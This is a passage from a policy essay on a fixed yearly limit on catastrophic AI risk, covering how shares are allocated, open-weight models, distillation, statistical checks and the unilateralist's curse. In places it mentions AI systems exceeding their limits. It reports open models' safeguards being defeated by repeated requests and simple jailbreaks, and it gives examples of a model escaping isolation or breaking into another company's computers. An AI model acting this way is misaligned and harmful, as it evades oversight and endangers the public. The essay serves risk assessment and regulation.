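| Hold a reserve | If the regulator holds back half of the total, existing developers have 0.01% each from the start | Existing developers, even if nobody enters |
| Make entrants buy shares | Existing developers keep 0.02% each until they sell | Entrants and their investors |
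| Raise the total | Everyone gets 0.02%, and the total limit rises to 0.2% | The public |

Shrinking every share treats old and new developers alike. With the invented costs from the previous section, this would cost developer A another $10 million a year and developer B another $30 million. But it works badly in the middle of a year. If each of the five existing developers has made two releases by the end of June, they have used half of the total, and ten developers have to share the remaining 0.05%. The regulator could admit entrants only on 1 January, but a wait of up to a year is long when rivals are often only months apart.

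A reserve spares existing developers these sudden cuts, but the regulator has to guess how many entrants will come. Holding back a fifth of the total would lower the five existing developers' shares to 0.016% each and leave room for one entrant on equal terms. The EU set aside 5% of the permits in its carbon market for new entrants between 2013 and 2020. For AI, 5% of the total would be 0.005%, a quarter of one developer's original share.

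If entrants have to buy, a 0.02% share would cost about $29 million at the price in the earlier permit example. A frontier developer could afford that, but its rivals might refuse to sell. Under the American sulphur dioxide rules, most new power stations received no free permits, but the government held back almost 3% of all permits and auctioned them every year so that the owners of existing stations couldn't shut newcomers out.

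Raising the total to 0.2% would add one expected death a year in the invented case. That could be reasonable if the regulator had based the limit on AI's benefits and the entrants brought enough new benefits. But a limit that rises with each new developer is in effect a limit per developer. Yearly auctions look better than the alternatives because they keep the total fixed and don't depend on a forecast of how many companies will enter.

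### Does a fixed total protect incumbents?

Critics can object that a fixed total turns an early start into a property right. Airlines have a similar right at Europe's congested airports, where an airline that uses at least 80% of a series of take-off and landing slots in one season can keep it for the next. Newcomers get priority for half of the slots that become free, but this helps little at an airport where hardly any slots become free. AI companies with large shares would also have a reason to lobby for a tight total, since it would hurt their future rivals most.

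A rule that made entry expensive would do the most damage in the market for open models, where competition is strongest. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and described the open market as far more crowded.

An extra 0.02% of risk endangers the public equally whether it comes from an old company or a new one. Shares favour incumbents when they are free and permanent, and a regulator can avoid this by auctioning shares that expire every year. A limit on risk also rewards a safer newcomer. With a 0.02% share, a company whose releases each carry a 0.001% risk could make twenty releases, while a rival at 0.005% could make only four.

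This reply doesn't address the cost of proving that a release is safe. If a convincing assessment costs $20 million, a developer with 1 million customers pays $20 per customer, while one with 100 million pays 20 cents. A regulator could reduce the larger developer's advantage by paying for the assessments itself. It should also exempt companies whose models are far below the frontier.

### Why open-weight models need a separate account

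A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, ban users, improve its safeguards and switch it off. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Others can then remove the safeguards, share copies of the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors.

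Developers build some safeguards into a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. AISI didn't need to undo it with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused a hacking task but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks that SaferAI set it.

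Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did little better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open models supports the same conclusion.

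A regulator should therefore count an open-weight release at the risk it would pose without safeguards. In the invented pathogen scenario, the model added 0.1 percentage points of risk a year with safeguards and 1 point without them. The open version alone would pose ten times the risk that the total limit allows.

Mistakes in the risk estimate also last longer when a model's weights are open. Suppose a regulator approves a model at an estimated risk of 0.005% a year and later finds that the true figure is 0.015%. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. If the model is open, the extra 0.01 percentage points must come out of other developers' shares. The last chance to correct the estimate is before release, so the regulator would want a larger safety margin. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks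 to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

Open release also makes it hard to measure risk per hour of use. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model on their own computers, so its use can grow far beyond Moonshot's capacity, and nobody has a complete count of the hours of use.

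How a regulator should count copies of a model depends on the harm. A thousand copies don't give one attacker a thousand times as much help, so for misuse the regulator can count the model once and estimate how many attackers will use it. But accidents and loss of control become more likely with every copy people run. Modified versions are harder still to count. If somebody retrains a model on virology and raises its risk from 0.005% to 0.008%, the regulator could count the extra 0.003 percentage points against that person, but not if the person is anonymous. The original developer's estimate therefore has to include modifications the developer could foresee.

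### A yearly flow and a growing stock

Suppose developers publish four open-weight models every January, and each carries a 0.005% risk a year for as long as it circulates. The yearly flow of new risk never exceeds 0.02%, one developer's equal share in the invented case. But in the fifth year there are 20 models in circulation:

4 models × 5 years × 0.005% = 0.1% a year

That is the whole limit, with nothing left for closed models. If developers then stopped releasing anything, the risk would stay at 0.1%.

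The stock grows more slowly if old models become less dangerous, for instance because companies fix the software flaws that those models can find. The table gives the yearly risk from all four-model batches together:

| Year | Closed models, withdrawn after a year | Open, risk stays constant | Open, risk falls by 20% a year | Open, risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
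| 2 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.036% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.067% | 0.039% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.089% | 0.04% |

If a model's risk falls by a fraction d each year, the stock levels off at the yearly flow divided by d. With a 20% decline, that is 0.02% ÷ 0.2 = 0.1%, so the stock approaches the limit but never passes it. The risk from a model used for hacking might fall at least that fast, but help with making a pathogen could stay useful for decades. An old model can also become more dangerous if people find better ways to use it.

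A regulator could make developers hold a share of the limit every year for each model still in circulation. A bankrupt company would stop holding shares while its models kept circulating, so it is safer to require a share at release that covers the model's whole expected risk. With a 20% yearly decline, that share would be 0.005% ÷ 0.2 = 0.025%. The 0.1% limit would then allow four open releases a year across the whole industry, which is also the number that would bring the yearly risk from all circulating models to 0.1% in the long run.

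All these sums treat the models as separate hazards. If the models are interchangeable to attackers, the stock stays at 0.005%. The true figure after five years is probably between 0.005% and 0.1%, and nearer the bottom for misuse than for accidents.

### How fast capabilities spread

The delay between closed and open models determines how soon an ability becomes available without enforceable safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

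The gap widens between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap on the day of release is more useful for a risk total, because that is when the ability starts to spread. Raschka found release-day gaps of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

The delay looks longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put it at six to seven months in October 2026, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for a closed model from March and 162 and 165 for two from April, but they warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so part of the six to seven months passed after its release.

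Other estimates are similar. AISI found that two recent open models matched closed models in hacking that were released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the June model matched a closed model from February in cyber and one from December 2025 overall. Epoch AI calculated that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

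The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Public benchmarks may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer.

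A few months' difference in when an open model arrives can change the total greatly. In the pathogen scenario, suppose a closed model with safeguards adds risk at a rate of 0.1 points a year, and an equally capable open model then raises the combined rate to 1 point a year. If the open model arrives after six months, the added risk over the first year is 0.55 points. If it arrives after three months, the added risk is about 0.78 points. In both cases, the closed developer counts only the 0.1 points from its own model.

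### How much risk do open models add?

Defenders of open release would object to counting help that attackers could get elsewhere as risk from an open model. Their usual method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), one of the works that GovAI cites for the spread of the concept of marginal risk in AI. An analyst identifies a threat, then examines the existing risk without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

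Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not shown how much risk open models added. When they worked through the example of finding software flaws automatically, they judged the added risk low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They were more worried about faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

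Newer evidence on software flaws is less reassuring. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. The model identified flaws from the fixes Mozilla published for its Firefox browser and built attacks on six recent releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and let a malicious website read a visitor's files. Skilled people could already do this, so the added risk comes from the lower cost and the larger number of people who can now do it.

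Real harm is harder to attribute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that even an accidental open release of Claude Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a step change. Anthropic had restricted access to that model in April because of its hacking ability. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of a change, but a surge of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and points out that a browser attack still requires someone to set up a website and bring victims to it.

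The October surge in disclosed flaws is weak evidence for either side. The count includes flaws that defenders found and fixed, and it doesn't separate flaws found with open models from those found with closed ones.

Open models also help defenders. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to an outside company, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. If an open model added 0.005 percentage points to the yearly risk but removed 0.002 by improving defences, only the net 0.003 should count towards the total.

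However, defenders can sometimes get these benefits without open release. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave its restricted model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This gave the chosen organisations a head start but left out everyone else, including small companies and many foreign ones.

The head start is also temporary. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that they no longer think anyone can keep strong hacking tools from malicious users. If nobody can, another open model with the same abilities adds little misuse risk, but the first open model with a new ability could add a great deal. The regulator would do best to focus its scrutiny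 on that first release. This reasoning is stronger for hacking than for biology, because defenders can't patch a biological vulnerability with a software update.

### The dispute over distillation

A closed developer can also speed up its rivals unintentionally if they train their models on the outputs of its stronger model, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes billions of tokens extracted through millions of requests, some routed through proxies to avoid geographic restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call these campaigns the core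 of the companies' strategy.

Others give distillation a smaller role. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which is based partly on more than 300 Chinese documents, two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several, while one US official calls it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) relays Moonshot's explanation that K3's progress came mainly from its own design, such as a new form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to each other). 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

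That is good evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend entirely on distillation. It doesn't show how much distillation helped, because the defences may have let some through and Moonshot could have used outputs it had collected earlier. The size of that contribution matters for a risk total. If distillation is the main cause of the short gap, American developers could lengthen it by guarding their models' outputs, and a regulator could charge them for failing to. If Chinese research is the main cause, better defences would lengthen the gap only slightly.

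### When the budget covers only some countries

At least seven Chinese developers now produce highly capable models and release them with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to US national security. An American or European regulator can't assign these developers shares of the fixed total or penalise them for exceeding them.

Suppose that the five developers in the invented case are inside a budget and seven others are outside it, each making four releases a year at 0.1%:

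| | Five inside | Seven outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 2% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Budget for the five | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Budget for all twelve | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The partial budget cuts the total by 40% but still leaves it 29 times above the limit. The reduction would be smaller if customers moved to developers outside the budget and those developers grew. It could be larger if open models outside the budget became less capable because they had fewer advanced models to learn from.

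A country can also forbid its own companies to host or sell a foreign model. This reduces accidents at home, but it doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker abroad can use the model against targets anywhere. Limits on chip exports can slow foreign developers, though Reuters notes that distillation could make those limits less effective. When a developer inside the budget publishes weights, the regulator likewise controls the release but not what people in other countries do with the model.

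A partial budget should limit the risk that the covered developers add and report the outside risk separately. If the regulator subtracted the outside risk of 2.8% from a 0.1% limit, the covered developers would have a negative share, and even closing all of them would not bring the total within the limit.

Bringing in the outside developers would require giving them shares, as with any new entrant. An equal split among twelve developers would reduce each share from 0.02% to about 0.0083%. The original five would give up more than half of their allowance, and the public's total risk would fall from 2.9% to 0.1%.

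## Checking whether the total is within the limit

A regulator that has set a total limit and divided it still has to check whether developers are keeping to it. In the invented example, the limit is a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, or 0.005% for each of twenty releases. AI has never caused such an event, so nobody can check the total by counting them. The regulator has to rely on clean records, smaller incidents and safety arguments, and most of this evidence comes from the companies it regulates.

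### What a clean record proves

If n releases each carry the same independent risk p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had never seen it.

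| Clean releases | Time at twenty a year | Upper bound per release | Compared with the 0.005% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 years | 3% | 600 times |
| 200 | 10 years | 1.5% | 300 times |
| 2,000 | 100 years | 0.15% | 30 times |
| 60,000 | 3,000 years | 0.005% | Equal |

The 95% means that if the risk were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains in a study of self-driving cars. It does not mean that the risk has a 95% chance of being below the bound. A clean decade has an 82% chance of happening if the risk is 0.1% per release and a 99% chance if it is 0.005%, so a bound of 1.5% is not a sign that the risk is high. An assessor who began with even odds between those two risks would end the decade only 55% sure of the lower one.

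*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar result for continuous operation. If observers know only that a system has run for some period without failing, they should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again. By the same formula, a 99.9% chance of getting through the next year would require 999 years without a failure.

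Other information can matter more than the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an assessor who starts by expecting a similar rate gets an upper bound of 0.11%.

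Frontier AI has no older product to provide such a starting point, so the initial belief would have to come largely from developers' own safety arguments. Zhao and colleagues describe a cautious way to combine such a belief with a record. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the risk per release is at most 0.001%, and then assumes the least favourable possibility consistent with that statement. In this example, confidence that the risk is below 0.005% would rise from 90% to 90.1% after 200 clean releases. Reaching 95% would take about 19,000.

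These calculations also assume that the releases are alike. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Releasing two hundred models that couldn't help anyone make a pathogen provides almost no evidence about the risk of releasing the first one that can.

A developer can reduce the risk from an unproven model by releasing it in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, in which safe use on a small scale gradually supports stronger predictions. Staged release works better for accidents than for misuse, because a single attacker among the first users could cause a catastrophe.

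If nobody can show that a system meets a limit, a regulator can refuse permission or openly accept a looser limit for a time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to demanding a very low probability of failure and then certifying systems by a method that can't establish it. They said the rules for aircraft software did this.

### What near misses add

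A near miss occurs when some barriers fail but the last one holds, such as when a model escapes its isolation but no one is harmed. Counting near misses doesn't tighten the bound by itself, even though they are far more common than catastrophes and so provide more data.

Suppose that 200 releases led to 30 near misses and the last barrier held every time (invented figures). Near misses then occur in 15% of releases, and the upper bound on the barrier's chance of failing is 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1.5% per release, the same as the bound from the clean record, because the number of near misses cancels out.

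Near misses are useful because they show which barrier to test. If the last barrier is a shutdown system, engineers can trigger it deliberately. About 9,000 successful tests would lower the bound on its failure probability to 0.033% and the bound per release to 0.005%, provided that near misses didn't become more frequent. Running these tests is far more practical than making 60,000 releases, but they have to resemble a real emergency. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible, and that doubts about the test itself then matter more.

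Smaller disasters provide another check. If the yearly chance of an AI-caused event that kills at least 1,000 people were 0.1%, and frequency were inversely proportional to deaths, an event that kills at least ten would happen about once a decade. Five or more of these in a decade would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time, so the total or the assumed relationship would almost certainly be wrong. A decade with none would not be surprising, so it is easier to show from smaller events that the total is too low than to confirm that it is right.

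A falling number of incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on how quickly take-overs by human drivers become rarer. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper suggests one reason for caution, which is that engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

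### When the safety argument is wrong

A safety argument can support a much lower figure than a clean record can, but only if it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore split the probability in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that a release carries a 0.005% risk. The argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 1%:

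0.005% × 99% + 1% × 1% = about 0.015%

This is three times the limit, and two-thirds of it comes from the possible flaw. An argument that claimed a lower risk but was no more reliable would hardly help, because even a claim of zero risk would leave the 0.01% from the possible flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, when the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly larger.

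A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them.

Ord and colleagues also examine an argument that an American particle collider had a chance below 2 in a billion of destroying the planet in each year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. It did contain an error, because it treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety even though people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers corrected this. Their new estimate was even lower, so the flaw had not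 hidden a real danger, but nobody knew that during those five years.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest figure to estimate. Putting it at 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the overall risk in the example to 0.006%, and putting it at 10% would raise the overall risk above 0.1%. A low figure is harder to defend for a model that has already broken into another company's computers than for a collider, since no one has seen a collider do anything dangerous.

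Ord and colleagues accept the possible objection that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower, but only for ordinary probabilities. When an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes flaws in the theory behind a risk estimate, in the model built on that theory, and in the calculation. For AI, a theory might be that tests reveal what a system can do, and a model might be a list of the steps in an attack. Repeating the arithmetic catches only errors in calculation. The designers of an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

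A second argument can protect against flaws in the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and their errors are independent, both are flawed in only one case in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example returns to about 0.005%. But full independence is rare. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs are hard for all of them. If the second argument were flawed in a fifth of the cases where the first was, the overall risk would be 0.007%.

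### Why errors do not cancel across developers

Errors in developers' estimates don't average out in the total if they all use the same tests and assumptions, as Dutch plants all used the same failure rates.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found such common assumptions in five frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025. Several treated a model's measured ability as its actual ability, although users may later draw out more ability. None allowed adequately for tests that miss a dangerous ability. The three writers expect superintelligence to end in disaster, but this criticism doesn't depend on that prediction.

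The example with a 1% chance of a flawed argument shows what sharing does to the total for twenty releases:

| | Twenty independent arguments | One argument shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one flawed argument | 18% | 1% |
| Yearly risk if one argument is flawed | 1.1% | 18% |
| Overall yearly risk | 0.30% | 0.28% |

The overall risk is almost the same in both cases, at nearly three times the total limit. But a regulator that inspected the independent arguments would have a fair chance of finding a flaw and correcting it. If the developers shared one argument, the regulator would probably find no flaw, and the agreement between developers would look like confirmation. In the one case in a hundred where the shared argument was wrong, every release would be dangerous at once.

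Adding upper estimates can greatly overstate the total risk. Suppose each of the five developers has made 40 releases without a catastrophe. Each developer's upper bound is then 3/40, or 7.5% per release, which comes to 30% for its four releases a year. Adding the five gives 150%, which is impossible for a probability. If the releases are similar enough to pool, all 200 together give an upper bound of 1.5% per release, or 30% for the year's 20 releases, a fifth of the summed figure. But if all five developers based their estimates on a test that missed the same ability, the true risk could be higher than every one of those estimates.

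Winkler and colleagues advise against using a 95% bound in further calculations, and would use the mean or the full range of possibilities instead. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound for the test's false positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the mean gave 5.3%. Similarly, staff who assumed a cautiously high false alarm rate for an AI monitoring system would underestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

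### The unilateralist's curse

Errors in risk estimates affect which models are released, because a developer that underestimates a risk is more likely to go ahead. The analysis so far has left this out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such errors make harmful actions too common whenever any one of several parties can act alone, even if everyone cares only about the common good and nobody's estimates are biased.

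Suppose five developers are each considering a similar release with a true risk of 0.02%, four times the limit. Each makes its own estimate, with the same error as in the pathogen example: 90% of estimates are within a factor of nine of the truth, and they are as likely to be too high as too low. Any one developer then has about a 15% chance of estimating the risk below 0.005% and going ahead. The chance that somebody does is

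1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

With ten developers it would be 80%. For every such release, the regulator would record an estimate at least four times too low, because the developers with higher estimates would have held back. So even if errors balance out across all the estimates, the estimates for the releases that happen would be too low on average.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. First, the developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, though this may not produce agreement and could spread dangerous information. Second, each developer can correct its own estimate by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group. In the example, each would have to release only if its estimate was below about 0.0017%, a third of the limit, to bring the chance of a release back to 15%. Third, the developers can keep their separate opinions and let the group decide,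 through an existing law or a majority vote. In the example, there is only about a 3% chance that at least three of the five would underestimate the risk badly enough to vote for release.

Shared errors and interests would still bias a vote among developers. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of including everyone the decision affects, and a regulator could represent the public. Giving every developer a veto would be a mistake, because the curse also applies to vetoes, where one developer's overestimate of the risk is enough to block a release. If the true risk were a quarter of the limit, there would again be a 56% chance that at least one of five developers would overestimate it enough to block the release.

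Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not support their principle, since people who defied the majority have often brought about progress. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession about history.

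Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that existing institutions often limit the problem. For example, a chemist can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate because later trials will catch its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and places future AI in all three categories. That fits the case here, since researchers can stop a drug trial after the first injuries, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

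### Estimates under a binding limit

A binding limit gives developers one motive to produce low estimates. Collman and colleagues argue that an honest figure could also discourage investors and alarm lawmakers.

Small adjustments are enough to bring an estimate below the limit. Lowering the probability of each of four steps in a risk model by a third cuts their product by 80%, so a true estimate of 0.025% becomes 0.005%, though each change might look like a reasonable judgement. A developer could also commission several outside estimates and submit the lowest. If the true risk is 0.02% and three honest assessors make the errors described above, there is a 39% chance that at least one estimate falls below the limit.

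**Outside estimates** therefore work best if the regulator chooses and pays the assessors and receives every result. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another try to demonstrate a danger, with the two taking turns to criticise each other's work. The second team should be rewarded for finding problems whether or not the release goes ahead.

If all developers use a common method, they have less freedom to choose convenient assumptions, and their estimates can be compared. But an error in the method then affects every estimate. A regulator could require the common method for the official figure and pay for a second estimate that shares as few of its assumptions as possible. When the method changes, developers should also report results from the old one. Otherwise an estimate could fall only because the method changed, which probably explains part of the fall in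 the Canvey Island figures.

A **safety margin** allows for honest error. In the example with five developers, requiring an estimate below 0.0017% to satisfy a 0.005% limit would offset the unilateralist's curse. The right margin depends on the number of developers and the size of their errors. A margin gives little protection against deliberate underestimates, because a developer that knows the margin can aim for the lower figure.

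**Scoring forecasts** gives developers a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't work for forecasts of catastrophe, because the lowest forecast always gets the best score until a catastrophe happens. A regulator could instead score the forecasts of more common events that are used to estimate the risk, such as whether outsiders will defeat a model's safeguards within a month.

The Brier score is a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose outsiders defeat the safeguards of five models out of twenty. A developer that gave each model a 2% chance of being defeated scores 0.24, and one that gave each a 25% chance scores 0.19. The regulator could then require a larger margin from the first developer. A developer that is regularly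 too optimistic about common events deserves less trust on rare ones, although skill at forecasting common events may not carry over to rare ones.

### Questions for an assessor

- **How sure are the people who produced the total?** In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini want every claim about safety to come with the confidence that its authors have in it. A 0.1% total that they hold with 60% confidence is a much weaker claim than one they hold with 95%.
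- **What would look different if the total were ten times higher?** At a 1% yearly risk, a clean decade would still have a 90% chance of happening. The developers should be able to name a test result or a number of near misses that would be unlikely at the higher risk.
- **How hard did anyone look for harm, and for how long?** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask this whenever a study reports no harm. A weapons project can take years, so a model that came out last month has hardly begun to build a record.
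- **How much of the total covers dangers that nobody has listed?** Collman and colleagues would have developers estimate the chance that they failed to foresee a dangerous ability, failed to detect it, or could not control it.
- **Which assumptions do all the developers share?** The assessor should recalculate the total with each of these wrong by a factor of ten. If one such error would break the limit, that assumption needs independent testing first.
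- **Did the estimates decide which models came out?** If so, the assessor needs the estimates for the models that developers held back as well, to see how far the released ones are from the average.
- **Who could have reported a higher figure, and what would it have cost them?** An assessor who expects to lose the next contract is not an independent check.
- **What happens if the total turns out to be wrong?** The regulator should know which models it could still withdraw and how long that would take.
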